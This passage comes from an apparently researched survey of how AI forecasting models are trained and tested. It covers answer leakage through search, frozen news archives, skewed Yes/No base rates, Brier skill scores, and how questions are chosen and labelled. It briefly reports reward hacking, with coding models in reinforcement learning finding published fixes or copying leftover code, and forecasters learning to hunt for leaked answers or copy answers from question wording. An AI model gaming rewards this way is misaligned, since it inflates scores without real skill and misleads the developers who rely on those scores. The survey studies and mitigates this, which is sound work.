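| Frozen web snapshot | Effects of ranking, if a live engine orders the results | Someone must collect the pages in advance |
| Questions that are still open | Crowd forecasts | Waiting for the outcome |

**Frozen news archives.** FABench, Wang and colleagues' benchmark, has an archive of about 20 million news pages that a web crawler captured before the forecast date of 1 July 2026. These pages cannot report later events, regardless of the publication dates printed on them. The search ranking also uses no information from after the forecast date.

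Forecast-Dojo takes its 18.8 million articles from the same crawler but dates them by the publisher's information where possible and by the capture date otherwise. If a newspaper publishes an article on 1 March and the crawler captures it on 10 March, a forecast dated 2 March could draw on up to eight days of later edits, unless the publisher recorded them. Forecast-Dojo also screens for leaked outcomes and makes no forecasts in the last two days before a question closes. This two-day gap helps with small dating errors and with results that become known just before the official announcement. It would do little for live search, where a page may contain edits from years later.

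An archive still provides much of the benefit of search. In FABench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a Brier score of 0.214 without search, 0.183 with the archive and 0.172 with a screened version of the live web. All eight models scored slightly better with the screened web than with the archive. Wang and colleagues take the small differences as a sign that little had leaked. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because leaks could have made up for poorer evidence on the web. The archive was weakest in technology, health and culture, where adding web search roughly doubled the improvement. The decisive sources in those areas are often company or regulator websites.

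In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model read every live search result and remove any that contained later information or revealed the answer. They explain that a page such as Yahoo Finance's price history for Apple has no single date, because new prices are added at the same address. With the filter on, five models' scores on 61 questions fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100.

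Some of that fall may come from losing legitimate evidence. The filter is given the answer, so it can misclassify a correct prediction as a leak. Wang and colleagues report that it withheld an award-nomination forecast published two days before the nominations were announced. If a filter removes correct predictions and leaves wrong ones during training, the model may learn that published predictions are less reliable than they are.

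Wang and colleagues' own filter checks only when a page's information became public, without access to the question or the answer. It withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages, and reviewing the pages for all their runs cost about $1,200. When they repeated the review of 3,087 pages with more reasoning, they found later information in only 14 pages that the first review had let through.

Murphy combined four safeguards against leaks: the search engine's date filter, a language model that reads the results, data tools that stop at the forecast date, and a block on addresses where the outcome might appear. A different language model then checked 2,272 search results. According to its labels, the filter caught 320 of 341 leaks but also discarded 30% of the clean results. For example, the filter rejected a page about the usual weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025.

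Only 1.5% of the results shown to the forecaster contained a leak, but it received about 18 results per question, so 14 of the 76 questions that used web search had at least one leak. Both models can make mistakes, and Murphy did not check their judgments against human ones.

**Claim-by-claim checking.** *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* examines the model's explanation instead of the pages it read. It splits the explanation into single claims, finds out when each became public, and estimates how much each affected the forecast. On questions that resolved after the cutoffs of all three models tested, later information accounted for 16.7% to 18.5% of the influence on the forecast with date-filtered search, and less than 1% without search. This supports El Lahib and colleagues' main finding with different models and a different measure.

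The proposed defence, TimeSPEC, discards the late claims, searches again, and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass the check. It reduced the share to between 2.7% and 4.2%. On a separate set of older questions, its Brier score was 0.003 to 0.015 worse than with date-filtered search alone. Part of that loss is desirable, since removing leaked answers should make a backtest score worse.

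A **frozen web snapshot** covers more kinds of sources than a news archive. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) provides tens of thousands of web pages for each of several hundred questions, and reports results comparable to those of live forecasts. The second edition, described in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents. However, Wang and colleagues point out that its search orders results using live Google search before dropping pages outside the collection, so the ranking may still reflect later events.

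Snapshots also have to be collected while the questions are open, so nobody can build a set for a period that has already passed. Running the forecasts is expensive too. According to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), the third edition costs about $1 per question with a leading model, or about $2,000 for all 1,907 questions. At that price, the roughly 65,000 forecasts in the Thinking Machines training run described earlier would cost about $65,000, though a smaller model would be cheaper.

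**Open questions.** FutureSearch, which makes the benchmark, still treats live tournaments as the final test. But a developer has to wait for the outcomes and cannot repeat the same test with a changed system. The wait also favours training on questions that resolve quickly, such as the next-day questions in *FutureWorld*.

### What leaking search teaches

In training, leaks can change how a model searches, because the outcome reward reinforces its searches as well as its final number. Suppose a model answers the missile question twice. In one attempt it finds the updated database and forecasts 99%, and in the other it finds analysis from 2021 and forecasts 80%. The first attempt earns the higher reward, so training makes its searches more likely. Over many questions, the model may learn to look for trackers and timelines that people keep updating, because they might contain the answer. This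 habit helps little with open questions, since no page contains the answer.

Leaks can also make the model overconfident. Suppose 40% of training questions come with a leak, close to the share for which Google returned a page with the answer, and the leaks always point to the right answer. For the other 60%, the evidence looks just as strong but is right only 70% of the time. If the model cannot tell the two apart, such evidence is right in

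0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%

of cases, so the Brier score rewards a stated confidence of 82%. On open questions, the same kind of evidence is right 70% of the time, and the model is overconfident by 12 points.

If the model can recognise leaks, for instance by the dates in the text, it can learn to be certain on questions with a leak and still say 70% on the rest. The leaks that are hardest to recognise therefore harm calibration most, and filters probably miss these too.

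A model trained with leaking search could also learn to infer that an event did not happen when the results never mention it. On an open question, no page can report the event yet, so the same habit would push the forecast too low.

None of these studies trained one model with leaking search and another with clean search, then compared the two on open questions. The closest evidence comes from training models to fix software bugs. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, in early training runs, models earned rewards by finding the published fix in a project's version history or by copying the missing code from leftover files. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the same problem and warns that reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit, which raises scores without making the model better at the task. Both teams removed material that contained the solutions. These cases support the worry that models learn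 to look for giveaways, but they provide no evidence about overconfidence because the tasks did not require models to state a probability.

The FABench results also suggest that a developer should not rely on a leak rate measured before training, because the rate depends partly on how a model searches. The filter withheld 13% of the pages returned by GPT-6 Sol's searches, but more than 20% of those returned by Qwen3.6-35B's. If training rewards searches that find leaks, the rate may rise. A developer could track this by recording the share of pages the filter withholds at each stage of training.

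## What does a skewed base rate teach a model?

A skewed base rate teaches a model to favour the common answer, which in most sets of forecasting questions is No. Murphy tested an AI forecasting agent on 200 questions from forecasting platforms, of which only 25 resolved Yes. On such a set, a model can earn a good score and look well calibrated while learning little about how to weigh evidence. It may then favour No too heavily on questions where Yes is more common.

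### How often the answer is Yes

The last column of the table gives the Brier score of a forecaster who states the set's base rate for every question.

| Set | Questions | Resolved Yes | Brier score of always stating that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, late 2025 | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Polymarket, late 2025 | 126 | 11% | 0.099 |
| Metaculus, late 2025 | 20 | 15% | 0.128 |
| Manifold, late 2025 | 44 | 18% | 0.149 |
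| Metaculus AI tournament, spring 2025 | 113 | 22% | 0.172 |
| Manifold, all years | not stated | about 36% | 0.230 |
| Kalshi, 2021 to 2025 | 1,531 | 42% | 0.244 |

The four sets from late 2025, some of them very small, make up Murphy's 200 ForecastBench questions. Nel (2025) collected the Kalshi questions for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* and kept at most two from each recurring series. The 36% comes from a blog post, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* Its author decided to withdraw the post after a reader pointed out that its filters used information from after the forecasts. One filter dropped markets that resolved within a week. Because a market often closes early when the event happens, this may have removed more Yes than No answers.

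Questions usually resolve No because most of them ask whether something will change by a deadline, and most things stay as they are over a few weeks. The Metaculus tournament, for example, asked whether Harvard would lose its tax-exempt status before July 2025. Shorter deadlines make No more likely. If an event has a steady risk that adds up to a 50% chance over a year, its chance is 16% over three months and 6% over one month.

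Platforms also split questions with many possible answers into separate Yes/No questions. Four temperature brackets produce one Yes and three Nos, and a conclave of 100 cardinals produces one Yes and 99 Nos.

The base rate also varies by topic within a platform. On Manifold it was 21% for geopolitics and 48% for stocks. In the 300 Kalshi questions that Nel used for testing, it was 21% for elections and 60% for companies.

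Questions written from news articles have the opposite skew, because journalists mostly report things that happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) notes that most questions derived from an article would resolve Yes. The base rate of a training set therefore depends on how people chose and worded the questions, as well as on how often events happen.

### What Mantic's score is worth

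Mantic's training run, described earlier, shows how much a forecaster can gain from the base rate alone. Always answering 18.8%, the previous tournament's Yes rate, would have scored 22.3 on the test that Thinking Machines describes. The score for each question is

100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened),

so 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight 100. If a share b of the test questions resolved Yes, always answering 18.8% earns an average of

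100 × [1 + b log₂ 0.188 + (1 − b) log₂ 0.812] = 70.0 − 211.1b.

Setting this equal to 22.3 gives b = 0.226, so about 23% of the test questions resolved Yes. Murphy counted 25 out of 113 from the published list, or 22%. With 25 out of 113, the constant forecast would have scored 23.3 rather than 22.3, so Mantic may have scored a slightly different set of questions.

The trained model scored 45.8, but a forecaster who read nothing and always answered 18.8% would have scored 22.3, so the proper baseline is 22.3 rather than 0. The untrained model was 16.3 points above this baseline, and the trained model was 23.5 points above it. On a scale where the baseline is 0 and perfect foresight is 100, training raised the model's score from 21 to 30. Both models look weaker on this scale, but the improvement from training looks proportionally larger.

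Some of the improvement may come from the base rate. A forecaster who always answered 35% would have scored 17.7 on this test, and would have gained 4.6 points by always answering 18.8% instead. Mantic's model gained 7.2 points in total from training. Mantic's post doesn't give the model's average forecast before and after training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from a general shift towards lower forecasts.

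### The base-rate shortcut

Older language models gave forecasts that were too high. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) collected 1,007 forecasts from twelve models on 31 questions. The median forecast was 60%, but only 14 of the questions (45%) resolved Yes. Current models may lean less towards Yes.

Training on questions that mostly resolve No quickly corrects a model's tendency to forecast too high. When a question resolves No, the lowest forecast in a group earns the highest reward. If 80% of the questions resolve No, a lower forecast therefore earns more reward on most questions, whatever the evidence was. The model will probably learn to give lower numbers before it learns about polling or court procedure, because each of those lessons applies to only a few questions.

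This shortcut can improve the Brier score more than any of the training runs compared earlier. Always stating a set's base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), by the formula derived earlier. On a set with a base rate of 20%, always answering 20% scores 0.16, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. That is a 36% reduction, while the training runs achieved 11% to 26%. The constant forecast is also perfectly calibrated on this set, though it doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

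The earlier comparison of five scoring rules showed signs of this shortcut, since much of the improvement came from moving forecasts, mostly down. Xu and colleagues also warn that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage base-rate forecasts in some training setups.

Without other evidence, a base rate is the best available forecast. But it matters whether the model has learned why the answer is usually No, for example that coups are rare and a month is short, or only that it is usually No in this set. The reasons still apply when the mix of questions changes.

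### Comparing scores from different sets

A Brier score means little without the base rate b, because forecasting b on every question scores b(1 − b). A score of 0.15 would be much better than this constant forecast on the Kalshi set (0.244) but much worse on the Polymarket sample (0.099). A developer who compared only a model's Brier scores on the two sets might conclude that it forecasts Polymarket questions better, when its score is lower there only because the outcomes are more lopsided.

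In 2025, Turtel and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.190 for their trained 14B model but gave no base rate for their test questions. If fewer than about 25% of the questions resolved Yes, forecasting that rate for every question would have beaten the model. The model's lead over o1 and its distance from the market price don't depend on the base rate, because all three forecast the same questions.

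The Brier skill score corrects for the base rate:

skill = 1 − Brier score / b(1 − b).

Skill is 1 for perfect foresight, 0 for always stating the base rate, and negative for anything worse. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis, calculated a skill of 0.398 for prices in 188,509 Polymarket markets, ranging from 0.264 in sports to 0.565 in politics. Human crowds can also do worse than the base rate. Only 16% of 6,082 Manifold markets about New Year's resolutions for 2024 resolved Yes, and their prices three days after opening had a skill of −0.28.

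Nel tested five language models in this way and reported a positive skill score only for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.057. The negative scores are doubtful, though, because Nel asked for the probability of Yes and some models seem to have given their confidence in their own answer instead. GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% on only one of the 300 questions. Its answers were right 65% of the time although only 40% of the questions resolved Yes, so it must often have answered No. The scoring would then have treated a No with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of Yes.

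### Why rare events count for little

The expression b(1 − b) also explains why average Brier scores give rare events so little weight. In the example from Paleka and colleagues described earlier, one forecaster predicted rare events perfectly but had no skill on coin flips. That forecaster scored worse than one who knew only the base rate of the rare events but cut the loss on the coin flips by 40%. Perfect foresight can reduce the expected score by at most 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance, compared with 0.25 on a coin flip. For events with a 1% chance, perfect foresight on about 25 questions reduces the total score as much as perfect foresight on one coin flip.

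The ranking reverses if we calculate the skill score separately for each kind of question and then average the scores. The first forecaster has a skill of 1 on the rare events and 0 on the coin flips, for an average of 0.5. The second has 0 and 0.4, for an average of 0.2. But 50 questions with a 5% base rate contain only two or three Yes answers on average, so the skill measured on them depends heavily on luck.

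A developer could use the same idea in training by dividing each question's Brier loss by b(1 − b), where b is the base rate for that kind of question. The score stays proper if the developer fixes the base rates beforehand, because the weight then depends on neither the forecast nor the outcome. However, a single surprising Yes on a rare-event question would cause a very large update.

### When the base rate changes

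Suppose a model is well calibrated on questions with a base rate of 20%, and someone then uses it on questions with a base rate of 50%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of Yes are the odds before seeing any evidence, multiplied by how much more common that evidence is in Yes cases than in No cases. If only the base rate changes, the second factor stays the same. The starting odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so every forecast's odds should be four times as high. In general,

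new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)],

where b is the old base rate and b′ the new one.

| Stated probability, learned at a base rate of 20% | Correct probability at a base rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% |

A forecast of 20% should therefore become 50%. A model that kept answering 20% to every new question would have an expected Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

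This correction is valid only if each kind of evidence is as common as before, both among the questions that resolve Yes and among those that resolve No. The original forecasts must also be calibrated, and we need a good estimate of the new base rate.

The base rate can change by the same amount even when this condition does not hold. Suppose 80% of the old questions concern long shots with a 10% chance and 20% concern favourites with a 60% chance, so the old base rate is 20%. The new set contains 20% long shots and 80% favourites, which raises the base rate to 50%. A long shot still has a 10% chance and a favourite 60%, so a model that recognises them needs no correction. Multiplying its odds by four would wrongly raise the forecasts to 31% and 86%.

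Real changes between platforms or topics are probably a mixture of the two cases. Knowing the base rate isn't enough to tell which case applies, so the safest check is to collect some outcomes from the new set and see how often events forecast at 20% happen.

Rewording questions can change the base rate without changing the events themselves. If a minister has a 20% chance of resigning by June, the correct forecast is 20% for "Will the minister resign?" and 80% for "Will the minister stay?" A model that has learned to give low numbers regardless of wording will give too low a number for the second question.

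*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* offers a hint of this problem. Training reduced one measure of contradictions by 15% overall across ten kinds of check, but contradictions rose by 46% on the check that compares a question with its negation. Most of the training questions were free-form, and the researchers did not test whether a skew towards No caused that increase.

### Balancing the questions

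The simplest remedy is to discard questions that resolved No until half of the rest are Yes. With a base rate of 20%, a developer keeps all the Yes questions and a random quarter of the No questions. The best constant forecast is then 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25, so a model no longer gains an advantage by giving the base rate as its answer to every question.

But discarding No questions introduces another bias. Random discarding exactly meets the condition for the odds correction, so a model that is calibrated on the balanced set gives odds four times too high on the original kind of question. It gives 50% for an event with a 20% chance and 17% for one with a 5% chance. Dividing the odds by four corrects the forecast, but the developer has to do this after the model has answered, and the answer itself still contains the inflated number. Discarding also wastes data, since balancing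 Murphy's 200 questions would leave only 50. Giving Yes questions four times the weight instead avoids the waste but causes the same bias.

A developer can avoid this bias by choosing questions using only information available at the forecast date. *Do Your Own Research*, for instance, kept only markets priced between 10% and 90%. This selection doesn't favour Yes or No outcomes among questions with the same evidence, including the price, so 20% is still the right forecast for an event with a 20% chance. But the model gets no practice with events that traders consider nearly certain or nearly impossible.

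Another option is to rewrite a random half of the questions as their opposites and swap the recorded answers. This gives a base rate of about 50% whatever the original rate was, and it doesn't distort the probabilities, because the opposite of a 20% event has an 80% chance. Giving the same number every time can then score no better than 0.25. The model may still learn that change is rare by noticing which wording describes a change, but that is at least a lesson about events rather than the word "Yes". Training on both versions of a question would also penalise contradictory answers. None of the training studies described so far reports testing this method.

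Developers usually correct the skew in questions written from news by altering them until some resolve No. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* had a language model replace key names or places in each question while keeping its theme. A search-based system then looked up the answers, with an error rate below 5%. The resulting base rate depends on how many alterations the developer makes, so it is a poor guide to how often such events happen.

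Balance also doesn't remove other shortcuts. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the Yes/No questions in an earlier news-based set that included altered questions. They estimate that over 90% of the set's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

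### Free-form answers and better baselines

Free-form questions avoid the imbalance between Yes and No because the model has to name an answer. Chandak and colleagues argue that Yes/No questions give noisy rewards because even bad reasoning has a 50% chance of success. The problem is worse on a skewed set such as Murphy's platform questions, where always answering No would be right 87.5% of the time.

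Free-form questions still have a different kind of base rate, the share of answers the model gets right. A model that is right 22.4% of the time and states 22.4% confidence on every question would average 0.224² = 0.050 under the 2q − q² score described earlier. After training on 20,000 free-form questions, Chandak and colleagues' model reached that accuracy and scored 0.086, so its confidence carried information about which answers were right.

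Forecasting skill did not carry over well between formats. The model trained only on free-form questions did not improve on Yes/No questions from Metaculus. One trained on 20,000 Yes/No questions from Manifold improved on the Metaculus questions but barely on free-form ones, where its score rose from −0.009 to 0.004. Training on 10,000 of each gave the best compromise. Free-form questions are therefore a useful supplement to Yes/No questions but not a replacement, at least for a developer who also wants good Yes/No forecasts.

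Reporting results against a baseline makes the shortcut visible. A single base rate for a whole test is an easy baseline, because a model can beat it just by knowing that stock questions resolve Yes more often than geopolitical ones. The market-price baseline that Murphy used, described earlier, is harder to beat. For questions without a market price, it uses the past base rate for that source and type of question. Of four AI systems, only Murphy's own scored significantly better than this baseline overall, although two of the others forecast only half the questions.

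Using such a baseline in the reward would not remove the shortcut, because the baseline cancels out in GRPO just as the crowd's score does. If the question resolves No, the lowest forecast still earns the highest reward.

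## Which questions get asked and kept, and are their answers right?

A question reaches a training set only if someone wanted to ask it, someone could settle it, and the answer came in time. Each condition changes the mix of questions, and some reveal outcomes. Most of the recorded answers are right, though a human check of one automated system found an error rate of about 5%. Errors at that rate hardly matter for a forecast of 50%, but they change the best forecast for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible.

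### What people ask about

Users of forecasting platforms write questions about what interests them. Paleka and colleagues reproduce the topic counts of ForecastBench, which draws on four platforms and five databases. The table combines the counts for the five databases.

| Topic | RAND | Manifold | Metaculus | Polymarket | Databases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and recreation | 0 | 42 | 10 | 65 | 0 | 117 |
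| Economics and business | 2 | 13 | 55 | 154 | 675 | 899 |
| Environment and energy | 0 | 2 | 37 | 7 | 52 | 98 |
| Health and biology | 0 | 8 | 71 | 3 | 215 | 297 |
| Politics | 3 | 16 | 128 | 188 | 0 | 335 |
| Science and technology | 5 | 66 | 172 | 15 | 1 | 259 |
| Security and defence | 3 | 9 | 109 | 12 | 3,220 | 3,353 |
| Sports | 0 | 65 | 18 | 468 | 137 | 688 |
| Other | 6 | 151 | 122 | 2 | 75 | 356 |
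| All | 19 | 372 | 722 | 914 | 4,375 | 6,402 |

Half of the Polymarket questions are about sports. Metaculus questions are spread more evenly across topics but lean towards science and technology. Manifold users ask many personal questions, such as whether they will go to the gym that day.

Security questions appear to make up half of ForecastBench. Nearly all of them come from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and follow one of two templates. In one, the forecaster predicts whether a country will have more events of some type over 30 days than its recent average. In the other, the forecaster predicts whether it will have more than ten times that average. Questions from other databases are about whether a share price will rise or a French weather station will record a higher temperature. A model could do well on thousands of these questions by learning how such numbers usually change,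 without learning much about wars or companies.

Polymarket's full catalogue is more lopsided than the ForecastBench sample. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 357,359 markets on sports, 243,242 on cryptocurrencies, 46,883 on politics, 22,152 on games and 20,330 on science. Sports and cryptocurrencies make up about 87% of the markets in these five topics, and science makes up 2.9%. Most of the cryptocurrency markets are on whether a price will pass a threshold or land in a range.

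A developer could balance the topics by taking 20,000 questions from each and still have 100,000. But many of those questions could still depend on the same event, as markets on a single day's bitcoin price do. Paleka and colleagues also point out that there is little evidence that skill on these mixes of questions applies to forecasting in general.

### What can be settled, and by when

Many questions are too vague or too personal to use. Halawi and colleagues collected 33,664 Yes/No questions and about 15,000 of other types from five platforms for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). They then removed ill-defined questions, along with Manifold and Polymarket questions with few forecasts or little trading.

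Requiring clear resolution criteria favours events that leave an official record, such as a vote, a court ruling or a published statistic. Someone who wants to know whether a government is losing its authority has to ask something narrower, such as whether it will lose a confidence vote by June, so a model trained on the question learns to forecast the vote rather than the loss of authority.

Researchers also need questions that have already resolved, but selecting for these can reveal the answers. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some event will happen within 12 years, and each event has a 5% chance per year. The honest forecast is 46%. After one year, about five questions have resolved Yes, and the developer leaves out the other 95 because they are still open. Every question in the training set has therefore resolved Yes, so the model scores best by forecasting 100% whenever the deadline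 is far away. On the original 100 questions, that forecast would have an expected Brier score of 0.54, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

Some real datasets contain questions whose answers can be deduced from the fact that they resolved early. Halawi and colleagues' dataset included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" among the questions that had resolved by January 2024. It could have resolved that early only if a war had begun. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset needed no forecasting for this reason. The share was at least 10% in the PROPHET benchmark, where all questions had resolved by August 2024.

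Early resolution can also imply No. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a 2025 dataset of resolved questions could include this one only if the answer was No.

Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the collection date. The developer therefore selects questions by deadline, not by whether they have resolved. The Sudan question is excluded until 2036, while a question with a December 2023 deadline is kept even if it resolved months early. This prevents a question's inclusion from giving away its answer, but it also removes nearly all long-range questions.

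Popularity filters remove many short-range questions. In the second half of 2024, between 1,000 and 6,000 Manifold questions resolved each month, and more than half of each month's questions had fewer than 12 forecasters. Requiring a minimum number of forecasters removes questions such as "Will I lift weights today?", but Paleka and colleagues found that it also removes many sensible ones, especially those that resolve before many people have seen them.

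A popularity filter can also reveal outcomes if it counts trades made after the forecast date. Suppose few people trade on whether a minister will resign until a scandal breaks. If the filter counts all trades up to the close, it keeps this question because of the scandal and drops similar questions about ministers who had no scandal. Resignations then look more common in the dataset than they were. Counting only trades made before the forecast date avoids the problem. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters in existing datasets.

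### Turning news articles into questions

Questions written from news articles avoid the shortage of questions on forecasting platforms and cover other topics. The largest open example is OpenForesight, the training set that Chandak and colleagues built for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They started with 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. Forbes supplied 44% of the articles, the Hindustan Times supplied 32%, and the rest came from the Irish Times, Deutsche Welle and CNN.

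The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions from each article. Each question came with background, resolution criteria and a short answer taken from the article. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, then checked and edited the questions.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written from the articles | 744,963 |
| Answer is clear, supported by the article and still in the future when the question is asked | 295,274 |
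| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Wording no longer reveals the answer | 150,500 |
| Answer is not a number | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the questions that reached the editing stage contained their own answers, although the instructions prohibited this. Llama dealt with about 90% of these by replacing the revealing words with general ones or rejecting the question, and a simple text search removed the rest. The whole training set cost about $2,200, or four cents a question.

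To test the effect of this filtering, Chandak and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on three versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, while training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed made it better. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter gave higher accuracy and a better Brier score than the 30,000 with the leaks removed, in a third of the training steps.

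The first result probably occurred because the model learned to find the answer in the question. If the background to a question about Ukraine's next prime minister mentions "Svyrydenko's confirmation", copying the name earns the full reward. A real question has no answer to copy, and the model may give too much weight to any name in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues offered such shortcuts as a possible explanation, and *Curating the Future*, the later version of their paper, states that they were the cause. The advantage of the 10,000 questions is harder to attribute to filtering alone, because they all came from Forbes.

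Once the data was clean, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept improving as it trained on more of OpenForesight, and its accuracy eventually rose by about 25 percentage points.

Ye and colleagues got mixed results when they applied the same training recipe to the much larger GLM-4.5-Air. Its multi-option Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another, and the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. The trained model called its search and reading tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the original model. Ye and colleagues suspect this was because it had trained on articles chosen in advance. If so, the weak result is due more to how the model received its evidence than to the questions.

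### Yes/No questions or free-form ones

Chandak and colleagues' comparison of training formats, described earlier, favoured a mixture of the two. Training on free-form questions alone raised the model's score on such questions from −0.009 to 0.086. The mixture, with half as much free-form data, raised it to 0.065, about three-quarters of that gain.

The questions in this comparison differed in source as well as format. The Yes/No questions came from Manifold and covered five years, because many of its markets resolve slowly, while the free-form questions came from Forbes articles. The model was released in April 2025, so its earlier training data may have contained the answers to many of the older Manifold questions. In that case, it would have been rewarded partly for recall. Testing the effect of format alone would require writing both a Yes/No and a free-form question about each event.

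In their final run, Chandak and colleagues put the 2,000 Yes/No questions from Metaculus in separate batches, because a random mixture would have left fewer than ten of them in each batch of 256 questions. They report that this separation was crucial for good Yes/No forecasts. The total number of questions of each type may therefore matter less than whether a batch contains enough of them.

### What the news gives away

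Journalists mostly report things that happened, which affects which questions get asked as well as the balance between Yes and No answers. Suppose a company closes early in 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. A model that writes questions from later news will rarely produce this one, because few people write about the revenue of a company that has closed, so the dataset will contain too few failures of this kind.

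The overly specific news questions mentioned earlier can also lead to poor scores for good reasoning. One of them, from a set that Dai and colleagues generated, asks whether a recall of apple juice would grow to cover several brands and 133,500 cases. A model that knows how such questions are written can infer that the number came from an article, and answer Yes. Without that knowledge, a model should say that something so specific is very unlikely, and it would score poorly.

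The weak classifier that did well on this set was a small language model from 2021, which Paleka and colleagues trained to answer the questions without any articles. It predated the events and was too weak to do much forecasting. In an appendix, they also report up to 80% accuracy on four-choice questions, where guessing would get 25%. After they rebuilt the question-writing process with a newer model and better instructions, accuracy on four-choice questions fell to 55%, still more than twice the rate for guessing. On balanced sets of Yes/No questions written by people, where guessing would get 50%, accuracy was 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold.

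A developer can run this test with little compute before training. A high score suggests that the wording predicts the answer, although some of the small model's success may come from real regularities, such as how often bills pass.

Late reporting can also make questions seem more recent than they are. If an article published in July describes something that was settled in March, a question written from it appears to be about July. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues used a model with a search tool to find when each answer had first become known, and kept only the 64% of questions that had been settled in the test period, which began in May 2025. They had also removed the 15% of questions that the searching model could not answer correctly.

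Chandak and colleagues skipped these checks for the training questions because of the cost. They gave the model articles published no later than a month before each recorded resolution date, which is a sensible margin if the date is right. If the event was settled four months before that date, the articles may report the answer. The training and test sets used different newspapers and different question-writing models, so we can't assume that a third of the training questions have this fault, but the share could be large.

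Chandak and colleagues checked the training labels by giving a 32-billion-parameter model each question with its source article. The model gave the recorded answer 95% of the time. This shows that the articles support the labels, but not that the events were still undecided on their forecast dates.

### Writing the questions before the event

Writing questions before the events avoids the biases of hindsight. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) did this with AI agents that search the web. In the autumn of 2025, the agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. All the questions were due to resolve between 15 October and 31 December.

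Bosse and colleagues kept a question only if other agents gave it the top rating for quality, clarity and whether an AI agent could find the answer later. After removing duplicates, they had 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the original questions. The largest group, 22.5%, concerned regulation and policy, such as whether the US drug regulator would approve a particular eye treatment by the end of the year.

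In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fourth opinion on the 131 questions where the agents disagreed. A human expert then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions. Three of these should have been annulled because the required data was unavailable, and the automated process failed to annul two of them. It also gave one false Yes and one false No, for a total of four errors.

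To allow for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues added one failure and one success to the counts before calculating each rate. This gives (3 + 1)/102 = 3.9% for unsound questions and (4 + 1)/102 = 4.9% for wrong resolutions, which they summarize as about 96% sound questions and 95% correct answers. The 95% interval for the rate of wrong resolutions is wide, from 1.6% to 9.8%.

Bosse and colleagues note that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. This comparison somewhat favours the automated system, because all of its questions resolved within about three months, leaving less time for something to go wrong. Expert forecasters read 149 of the generated questions and judged 8% of them so ambiguous or flawed that they were unlikely to resolve successfully.

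The hardest answers to confirm are those where nothing happened. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so a lack of reports is good evidence for No. It is much weaker evidence when the question is whether the US Treasury added five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got that question wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that no names had been added. An agent that regularly makes this mistake will record No for obscure events that did happen.

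Careful human checking takes much longer than automated resolution. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help. At that speed, checking all 52,183 OpenForesight questions would take about 11,300 hours. A developer can realistically check only a random sample, which estimates the overall error rate but doesn't identify the wrong labels in the rest.

When questions are written in advance, the developer also has to wait for the answers. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, shorten the wait with a system that reads 125 news sites each day and writes questions due to resolve the next day.

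### Disputed outcomes

On Polymarket, people with an interest in how a question is answered help decide the answer. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and anyone can challenge the proposal for a limited time. If the challenge goes ahead, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer.

Few proposed outcomes are disputed. Jia and colleagues count 4,334 disputes against 2,123,464 proposals, or about one in 490. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a higher figure, about 1.5%, for UMA proposals in general. Neither figure measures how often answers are wrong, because a disputed answer may be correct and a wrong answer may go unchallenged in a market with little money at stake.

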